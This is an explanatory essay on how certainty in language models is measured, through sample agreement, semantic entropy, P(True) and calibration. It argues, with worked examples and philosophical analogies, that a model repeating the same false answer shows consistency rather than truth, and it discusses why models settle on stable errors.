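# Model certainty and factuality: when a language model consistently repeats a false statement

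## What does it mean for a language model to be certain?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Such models sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose, and researchers have built many methods for catching them. One large family of methods measures how certain the model is. Researchers often do this by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, on the theory that a model with no information about a fact will produce a different guess each time. But a model can also produce the same false answer each time.

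*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on cross-checking chatbot answers, shows three answers that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo gave to the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" All three were "no". Two gave 7 and 13 as divisors, and the other gave 7 and 19. But 3691 is prime, since none of the 17 primes below its square root, including 7, 13 and 19, divides it evenly.

The "no" is a stable error, a false answer that the model gives in all or nearly all of its attempts. The second divisor is a scattered error, a false answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Whether the model was "certain" depends on how one measures certainty and which of its claims one means.

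### From probabilities to answers

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes for non-specialists how a model generates text. Given some text, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for more likely continuations, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it might pick "David" and then "Fincher". One complete answer is called a sample. A second sample can differ because the software picks its tokens at random again.

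A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds. The probability of token k, whose logit is xₖ, is

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "No" with a logit of 3 and "Yes" with a logit of 1. The probability of "No" is 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. Temperature changes the gap between the probabilities but not their ranking. As it approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and the result is the greedy answer, the text produced by taking the most probable token at every step. This is usually close to the most probable answer overall, though a less likely first word can occasionally lead to a more probable answer. Greedy answers to the same prompt agree with each other more or less automatically, so methods that count agreement sample at a higher temperature.

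Users can also restrict which tokens a model samples from. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Keeling and Street point out that a p close to zero would nearly force the answers to agree, whatever the model had learned. An agreement rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 with neither restriction is the least arbitrary choice, since it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training.

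### What the common measures pick up

Certainty here means how concentrated the model's probability distribution is on one answer. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

The most direct measure of a model's certainty is the probability it assigns to each token. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, contrast two openings, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". After the Messi opening, "footballer" should get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After the John Smith opening, the distribution should be nearly flat, and whichever continuation is sampled will probably be false. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers always look unlikely. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities corrects for length but not for wording.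 A model that puts nearly all its probability on Paris may still split it between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so that no single sentence looks very probable.

P(True) avoids the wording problem by asking the model to judge whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then showed it the question again with that proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They recorded the probability on "(A)". This is still a token probability, but the token represents a judgement on the answer. P(True) depends a good deal on the prompt format. With no worked examples in the prompt, it was near 50% for typical samples. It separated right from wrong short answers better when the prompt also listed five of the model's samples for comparison.

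One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This requires no access to its probabilities, but in small models the stated number carries little information. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with 988 grade-school maths problems. The model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it got only 65.1% of the problems right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

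Agreement among samples looks at behaviour instead. SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, works on passages of several sentences:

1. Generate the main passage at temperature 0.
2. Generate 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. Take each sentence of the main passage and check it against each of the 20. In one variant, a language model reads the extra passage and answers whether it supports the sentence.
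4. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the 20.

A sentence that 15 of the 20 passages support scores 0.25, and a sentence that none of them support scores 1. Other variants replace the yes-or-no question with a similarity score or a classifier that detects contradictions. The method is appealing because it works on any chatbot that returns text, without a database or access to the model's internals. It therefore uses no facts from outside the model to compute the score.

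### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is a single number that measures how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed the measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In one of their examples, they asked a model "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the right answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

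Suppose that of ten sampled answers, five are G12C, three are G12D and two name some other protein. The algorithm first sorts them into clusters by meaning. Two answers have the same meaning if they entail each other, that is, if each implies the other when read as a reply to the question. "Paris" by itself implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris", and the reverse holds too. The algorithm compares each sample in turn with the first member of every existing cluster. The sample joins a cluster if the two entail each other, and starts a new one if it matches none. A second language model makes these comparisons; Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 after checking its judgements against those of human raters.

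The sorting leaves clusters of five, three and two, with shares p of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Semantic entropy is the sum over clusters of −p log p:

| Cluster | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|
| G12C | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| G12D | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Other protein | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If all ten samples land in one cluster, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. If all ten mean different things, the entropy is about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If the labels in the table were swapped, so that G12D had five samples and G12C had three, the entropy would still be 1.03. Ten samples of G12D would have an entropy of 0, as would ten samples of the right answer.

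Counting the answers in each cluster like this is the "discrete" version of the method. The full version weights each cluster by the probabilities that the model gave to the sequences in it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method does not cover errors that a model repeats consistently.

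### Which claim, and what counts as the same answer

The entropy of the three answers about 3691 depends on how they are sorted. Sorting them by verdict gives one cluster, "not prime", and an entropy of 0. Sorting them as whole sentences gives two clusters, because being divisible by 7 and 13 is a different claim from being divisible by 7 and 19. The clusters hold two thirds and one third of the answers, so the entropy is 0.64 nats. Sorting them by whether 7 is a divisor gives an entropy of 0 again, because all three answers include that false claim. Three samples are too few to estimate a distribution, but the choice of sorting would matter with three hundred as well. Zhang and colleagues mark the three answers as consistent, which amounts to sorting by verdict.

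A longer text makes many claims, so a measure of certainty has to specify what it applies to. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This gives a separate entropy for each claim.

Even with the claim fixed, the judge has to decide how small a difference between answers should count. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service where some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The algorithm put them in separate clusters and flagged the model as uncertain, although the answers didn't conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite error, in which the system merged "brain" with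 "central nervous system" although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

There may be no correct level of detail for clustering answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, instructed its clustering model to group answers that recommend the same drug or the same drug class, and calls the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes an alternative to hard clusters, kernel language entropy, which links answers with graded weights so that two answers can be related without being equivalent. That would suit a pair like "7 and 13" and "7 and 19" better than a yes-or-no decision.

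### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers test whether a measure of certainty is useful by comparing it with the correct answers to many questions. They mostly look for two properties.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident if only 55 are. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. After further training on human feedback, the probabilities appeared poorly calibrated, but recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the error. Calibration is a property of the whole batch, so a model that is perfectly calibrated at 95% confidence still gives five wrong answers in every hundred, with the same confidence as the rest.

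AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three right answers suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we add a stable error, a wrong answer with a suspicion score of 0, it scores below all three right answers, and the AUROC drops to 5/9, or 0.56.

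A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gets 65% of questions right and reports 65% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every suspicion score in the example would ruin any calibration they had but leave the AUROC unchanged.

AUROC can also show how much the choice of clustering rule matters. *Anchor and Check* (2026) scored short trivia answers first by exact text match and then by entailment. Switching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, even though entailment stops paraphrases from counting as disagreement. In an audit of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong merges. The effect is small and comes from two sets of short questions and a small entailment model,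 but it suggests that a more sophisticated test for "same meaning" does not necessarily give a better detector.

### Certainty, justification and truth

In ordinary speech, "it is certain that 3691 is composite" can report how sure someone feels, how good their grounds are, or a fact about the number itself. Philosophers separate these meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) calls a belief psychologically certain when the person who holds it is supremely convinced of it, and epistemically certain when it has the highest possible standing as knowledge. Moon's *Certainty* illustrates the psychological kind with Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence. Stanley's *Knowledge and Certainty* (2008) ties the epistemic kind to knowing something, or being in a position to know it, on the basis of evidence. Nobody can know a falsehood,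 so certainty in this sense guarantees truth.

None of the measures above comes with that guarantee. The three samples suggest that the model is highly certain 3691 is not prime, but it is prime. Someone who works through the 17 divisions has justified certainty of this, regardless of what any model answers. Feeling sure because three answers match is only psychological certainty, unless there is some further reason to think that this model's consistent answers to similar questions tend to be true.

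A model's certainty may not be the same kind of thing as Fred's. Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, meaning real internal degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current techniques would detect credences reliably, partly because models assign probabilities to tokens, and these probabilities change when someone rewords the question.

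Later work adds evidence that something inside the model functions as confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded its token probabilities, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The model abstained on 56.6% of them. Each 0.1 increase in confidence, as measured by the earlier token probabilities, lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The model's stated confidence also independently predicted abstention, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. The researchers conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state.

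They then intervened on that state in another model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to its internal activations while it answered. Moving from the strongest low-confidence setting to the strongest high-confidence setting cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Some decline is natural because the model was now attempting questions it would otherwise have skipped. The intervention raised the model's confidence without giving it new information about the questions.

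## Why does repeated agreement not show that an answer is true?

If an uncertain model gives varied answers when sampled repeatedly, then a model whose samples all agree is certain. This agreement shows that the answer is correct only if we also assume that the model is right when it is certain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes that assumption, reporting that models' errors become more concentrated when they reason before answering.

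The objection to treating agreement as truth can be written as an argument:

1. Repeated samples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, so taking more of them only measures that distribution more precisely.
2. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings determine the distribution. The fact in question can change while all three stay the same.
3. So the same samples, and any score computed from them, can accompany a true answer or a false one.
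4. Therefore agreement among samples does not establish that an answer is true.

The conclusion is only about establishing truth. Agreement could still be good evidence, in the way that a barometer is good evidence about rain.

### More samples measure the model, not the world

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, state the first step mathematically. Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let π be the largest of these probabilities. As the number of samples grows, the share that give the most common answer converges to π. This limit does not depend on which answer is correct. They studied models that read charts, and they redrew each chart in several styles instead of resampling, but their proof assumes only independent draws from one distribution.

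With few samples, the measured agreement is also too high on average. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers, so π is 50%. Three samples must split 3–0 or 2–1, so the leading answer gets at least two thirds of them, and 75% on average. With 25 samples, the average is still about 58%. More sampling is worth doing because it removes this bias, but the measured agreement then approaches π, not the probability that the answer is true.

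Step 1 makes the modest assumption that the samples are independent, which holds if each starts from the same prompt, with fresh random numbers and no access to the earlier answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes two possible sources of agreement on a wrong answer, a stable preference for that answer on that question and further dependence between the samples. Only the stable preference matters for the argument here, because even independent samples will repeat a false answer if the model gives it a high probability.

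Raising the temperature changes how often a model gives each answer, but often not which answer is most common. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, sampled five open models 25 times per question at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. The most common answer changed in only 2.9% of question-model pairs. They then tried several ways of combining the samples, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence, but none was consistently more accurate than a single sample.

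### Change the world and keep the model

Suppose a model finishes training in spring, when Ana Ruiz is mayor of a town, and its training text includes that fact. Asked who the mayor is, it answers "Ana Ruiz" ten times out of ten. In autumn Ruiz loses an election. The model has not changed, so the same prompt still produces the same distribution and, with the same random numbers, the same ten answers. The semantic entropy is still 0, and the token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True) are also the same, even though the answer is now false.

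Any rule that accepts or rejects the answer based on these outputs must make the same decision in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the model would respond to each rewording identically in both cases. A model trained on text saying that an election was due might give a hedged answer, but the answer would be just as hedged if Ruiz had won. Telling the two cases apart requires information that differs between them, such as a search result or newer training data.

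*Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting false output, defines an error in terms of both the output and the evidence used to judge it. One kind of evidence it allows is a dated record of world knowledge. Under this definition, whether "the mayor is Ana Ruiz" is an error depends on the date specified.

The model in the earlier example wrongly answered "no" three times when asked whether 3691 is prime. Suppose it also answered "no" three times when asked about 3693. That answer would be right, because 3693 is 3 × 1231. The agreement score is the same for both questions, so we can't tell from the score alone which answer is right.

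*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives true statements. It models a "world" as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds but isn't told which one is actual. It receives an endless stream of true statements from the actual world and must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether everything a given language model produces is true. For most lists of worlds this is impossible. Roughly, a statement that hasn't appeared in the stream may be false, or it may be true and appear later. If the stream also includes false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable list, because any falsehood the model produces will eventually appear with its label. These results assume unlimited time, no prompts and no errors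 in the data, so they don't predict how well a practical detector will do. But a method that only resamples a model has less information than the detector in the impossible case, because it receives no statements labelled as true.

One could defend the score as accurate, since the model was certain of "Ana Ruiz" and an entropy of 0 reflects that certainty. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) consider this defence in *Position*, which argues that most uncertainty measures are a form of clustering and can show how closely answers group together but not whether they are correct. They accept the distinction between measuring belief and measuring truth, but reply that a safety tool has to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge these measures by AUROC, which is calculated using correct answers. This is a fair criticism of how people advertise and use the scores, but the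 defence still correctly describes what they measure. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) likewise says that without outside knowledge, a detector can measure only a model's confidence or self-consistency.

### Several copies of the morning paper

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses this kind of checking in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines someone who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, and who checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that this helps only if his memory of the page is correct, which nobody has tested. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". He compares the check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

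Asking a model the same question again is like checking a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. If the copies differ, something went wrong in the printing. If they match, the buyer learns that the press is consistent, but learns nothing new about the events in the story. If the paper is reliable, the story is probably true, but the first copy was already enough to justify believing it.

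The newspaper comparison fits errors that stay the same across samples exactly, but it is a poor fit for errors that vary. Sampling a language model is more like buying copies of a newspaper whose press prints a random name whenever the reporters failed to find out who did something. Comparing copies would reveal these guesses, because the name would vary, but a name that stayed the same would be whatever the reporters had written down, which could still be wrong.

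### Witnesses who agree

People sometimes treat agreement as strong evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the standard example, which the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave in 1946. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone may count for little, but their agreement makes the story highly probable, because a false story would be "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices" that liars and guessers who had not conferred would be unlikely to pick the same one.

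Agreement between witnesses can make them much more likely to be right. Suppose there are 101 possible culprits, all equally likely at the start. Each witness names the right one 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 100 innocent people at random. If two witnesses name the same person, the chance that they are right is 55%, and with three it is 93%.

The calculation uses Bayes's rule. Let A be the claim that the named person did it, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. Then

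odds of A after both reports = prior odds × [P(E₁|A) / P(E₁|not A)] × [P(E₂|A, E₁) / P(E₂|not A, E₁)]

Each bracket is the probability of a report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. Here each ratio is 0.1/0.009, or about 11, so each witness multiplies the odds that A is true by about 11. Two things can eliminate this effect.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the witnesses are not independent. If the second witness just repeats the first, the second report is certain whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) cites Lewis's remark about otherwise unreliable reporters who "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson adds that independence comes in degrees, so a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without eliminating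 it.

Agreement may also fail to show that an answer is true because the reports lack credibility. Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, a philosopher who at the time held that beliefs are justified by fitting together, replied in 1985 that independence was enough, since sufficient agreement would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Olsson proved that BonJour's claim fails if independence means that each report depends only on the fact it reports. If a report taken alone doesn't change the probability of A, its bracket is 1, and multiplying the brackets of any number of such reports still gives 1. In the example, witnesses who picked at random from all 101 people would sometimes agree, but when they agreed they would be right only 1 time in 101. Michael Huemer, who had earlier published a similar proof, later proposed different definitions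 of independence and credibility that make BonJour's position at least consistent. According to the encyclopedia entry, nobody has shown that agreement must raise the probability under those definitions.

Agreement between sources makes an answer more likely to be true when the sources are credible and independent. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, by Bovens and Hartmann, begins from the intuition that the more coherent a body of information is, the more confident we may be in it, other things being equal. Other things are not equal for repeated samples from a language model. The samples are usually credible, since one answer from a good model is much more likely to be right than a random guess, but they are not independent. Although no sample influences another, they all come from the same network with the same training, and if that training left it with a false belief, every sample will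 tend to express it.

The number of possible answers matters too. Lewis's argument relies on there being many different false stories to tell. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two wrong samples will agree.

### Condorcet's jury, forwards and in reverse

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority vote can be far more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as more people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p, so the correct answer wins when p is above one half.

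The same proof shows that if p is below one half, the share of correct votes still approaches p as the number of votes grows, so the majority ends up wrong.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The probability p that a language model's sample is right differs between questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of eight questions and 40% of the time on each of two others. Across all ten, one sample is right 80% of the time. A majority of 5 samples is right 85.7% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only 80.4% of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the two harder questions.

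Models answer some real questions correctly much less than 40% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on the two-option questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Accuracy was 5.7%, while random guessing would give 50%. The set was small, but a result that low is hard to explain as bad luck, and they conclude that something systematically biases the models toward the wrong answers. They also asked about events after the models' training, and every method of combining answers did about as well as chance, even with 125 votes per question pooled from five models.

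Condorcet's theorem needs a different form when all the voters rely on the same information, and Dietrich and List (2004) provide one in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In the classical theorem, the state of the world affects each vote directly. In their version, it produces a body of evidence, which then produces the votes. They give the example of someone who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". That person would naturally infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too. Under the classical assumption, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

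Dietrich and List prove that when jurors all share the same evidence, adding more of them removes only the effect of individual mistakes in interpreting it. The majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a jury of a thousand will be as wrong as a jury of twelve. In a language model, the trained network takes the place of the evidence. Facts influence the text that people write, the text shapes the network, and the network produces the samples. Sampling again repeats only the last step.

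### How agreement can still be good evidence

The same chain explains why agreement is often some evidence of truth. Most of what people write about settled facts is true, and a model that has learned a fact well will tend to repeat it, while a model that has learned nothing about a question will often give different answers each time. Agreement can therefore separate the questions the model has learned an answer to from those it hasn't. If most of the learned answers are true, the model will be more accurate on the first group than on all the questions together.

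Take an invented model and 1,000 questions. It always answers 700 of them correctly. On 60 it always gives the same falsehood. The other 240 are unsettled: each sample is right one time in three, and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers with equal probability, so each wrong answer has a probability of 1/9. Someone takes several samples per question and keeps only the questions on which all of them agree. On an unsettled question, k samples are all right with probability (1/3)ᵏ, and all give the same wrong answer with probability 6 × (1/9)ᵏ. The average results, to the nearest whole question, are:

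| Samples that must agree | Right answers kept | Stable errors kept | Scattered errors kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 60 | 160 | 78.0% |
| 2 | 727 | 60 | 18 | 90.3% |
| 3 | 709 | 60 | 2 | 92.0% |
| No limit | 700 | 60 | 0 | 92.1% |

Asking the question a second time removes more than half of all the errors. This check takes little compute and needs no outside information about any particular question, but it also discards some right answers, 71 of them when three samples must agree. Zhang and colleagues point out that self-consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. In one of their examples, ChatGPT correctly answered a question about US senators at zero temperature, but several of its samples at a higher temperature were wrong.

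More matching samples soon stop adding evidence that an answer is right. In the witness formula, the second sample multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 2.6, the third by 1.2, and later ones by almost exactly 1. By then, the matching answers are 700 right ones and 60 stable errors, so accuracy levels off at 700/760, or 92.1%. In general, if R questions always get the right answer and S always get the same wrong one, accuracy tends to R/(R + S).

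With a different mixture of questions, accuracy levels off much lower. If the model always answers 300 questions correctly, has stable errors on 200 and is unsettled on 500, one sample is right 46.7% of the time. Accuracy rises to 60.0% when two samples agree and 60.9% when three do, then falls back towards 60%, the share of settled questions (300 of 500) that the model answers correctly. It slightly exceeds 60% at three samples because, when all three agree on an unsettled question, they are right 82% of the time. But agreement on unsettled questions becomes rarer with every added sample, so these questions have less and less effect on accuracy.

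The example makes agreement more reliable by spreading the wrong answers over six alternatives. If each unsettled question had a single wrong answer with a probability of two thirds, accuracy in the first mixture would be only 81.3% when two samples agreed and 84.4% when three did. Khanbayov and Kurban give a condition for trusting agreement. If no single wrong answer ever has more than 1/L of the total probability of error, then any answer with a true probability above 1/L must be right. Its frequency in a few samples is only an estimate of that probability. With wrong answers spread evenly over six alternatives, L is 6 and a probability above one sixth is enough. For a stable error, L is 1, and even complete agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right. When their chart-reading models favoured a wrong answer, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so the leading wrong answer typically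 had between two thirds and three quarters of the probability of error. Calculating L requires the correct answers, so a user has to measure it beforehand on other questions and hope that it carries over.

Stable errors are common enough for the ceiling to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked trivia answers from two models by drawing three more samples of each. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Chen and colleagues argue on similar grounds that consistency is not an adequate stand-in for correctness. They think a high AUROC mostly reflects easy cases, in which the model is wrong and also unsure. In the worked example, 60 of the 62 errors that remain when three samples agree are stable, which supports their argument about the errors the method misses. But the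 method is still useful because accuracy on the answers it keeps rises 14 points, to 92%. Whether that is high enough depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

Users who see only the samples can't tell which ceiling applies. In the first mixture, unlimited sampling would show complete agreement on 760 questions and varying answers on 240. If the model were instead always right on 60 questions and had stable errors on 700, the pattern of agreement would be the same, but the ceiling would be 60/760, or 7.9%. Users can find out which model they have only by checking some of the unanimous answers against another source. If they check 100 at random and find 8 wrong, they can expect about 92% of the other unanimous answers to be right, as long as the facts have not changed since the check.

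## Why do models settle on false answers?

A model that is guessing tends to give different wrong answers. If it gives the same false answer every time, something must favour that answer over the others. This bias can arise while the model is learning from text, or later, when people train it further, let it reason before answering, or word a question in a certain way.

### Falsehoods in the training text

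Language models learn by imitating text, and people write many false things. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the text a model trained on. It contrasts this with a failure to learn, such as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Better training should reduce mistakes like that. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often repeat this superstition, so a model that imitates text better is more likely to repeat it too.

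Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health and law. They tested an initial batch on GPT-3 and kept the 437 questions that it didn't consistently answer correctly, then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided stating anything false, so "I don't know" passed. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. But they did better on questions with the same wording pattern and no misconception behind them, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, caused the false answers.

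TruthfulQA is weaker evidence about stable errors than about errors in general, because its main scores come from one greedy answer per question and don't show how often a model would repeat a falsehood when sampled. Famous myths are also less of a problem than they were in 2021. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) says that base models, which have only learned to predict text, may reproduce factual errors from that text, but that the later training that turns them into assistants reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Obscure falsehoods that nobody thought to correct may be more persistent.

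Training might weed out falsehoods by itself, because true statements are consistent with each other, unlike errors. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would assign 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% to wrong ones.

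The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, put 59.0% on the correct solution when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a rule. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution in either case. So training partly filtered out random errors, but the model learned a consistent falsehood about as readily as the truth. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The 86-million-parameter model then put 55.6% on the correct version, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

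These models are tiny. Also, a model split evenly between the true and false answers would give the false one in only about half of its samples, which is not a stable error. The false version would probably have to be much more common in the text than the true one to produce a stable error this way.

### False answers learned from true text

A model can also learn to state a falsehood confidently from text that contains no errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They linked surnames to attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. A person had the attribute assigned to their surname with probability ρ, which set the strength of the link, and a random one otherwise.

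Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a model is asked about someone who was not in its training text. Guessing the usual birth city for that person's surname is sensible, because it is right about nine times in ten. But the model can't recognise the exceptions, so it answers just as confidently when the guess is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that models made more of these high-confidence errors as ρ rose. They also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but this worked less well when ρ was high, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

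The researchers looked for the same pattern in four existing models, including GPT-5, by collecting ten answers to each of a set of short factual questions. A model's answers to a question agreed more when the names in the question and in the most common answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This fits the surname experiment but is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not vary how often the names appeared together, and names in a true answer also tend to appear alongside those in the question.

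A shortcut may explain why gpt-3.5-turbo kept answering that 3691 is not prime, although it is. About three quarters of odd numbers of that size are not prime, so a model that had learned only this would do fairly well by always answering "no".

### Facts that have changed

Some of the false answers that models consistently give were once true. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 3,511 questions written for the study, about who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations or owned companies in particular years. One of the models, Llama 2, named Tom Wolf when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor when the model's training text ended in September 2022, but Josh Shapiro replaced him in January 2023.

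A model can give an outdated answer even when the fact changed well before its training text ends. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in 2020. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used 18 questions about recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, and found that no model's answers pointed to a single year. A likely reason is that some older facts appear in far more text than the newer ones that replaced them. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves, even though they had learned the new fact.

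Elbadry and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty as entropy, which averaged 1.12 for correct answers about facts that had not changed, 1.99 for answers that named a past holder of the post, and 2.93 for answers that named someone who had never held it. They argue that outdated answers are relatively confident because the model is retrieving something it learned, not inventing a name. On average, 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer. That figure would be 50% if being outdated made no difference to confidence, so outdated answers tend to be less certain than correct ones.

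As with the mayor in the earlier example, a change that came after training can't have caused the extra uncertainty. The questions probably differ in other ways. Posts that frequently change holders give a model several past names to choose between, and a question about a year after the training text ends may be harder to answer with confidence.

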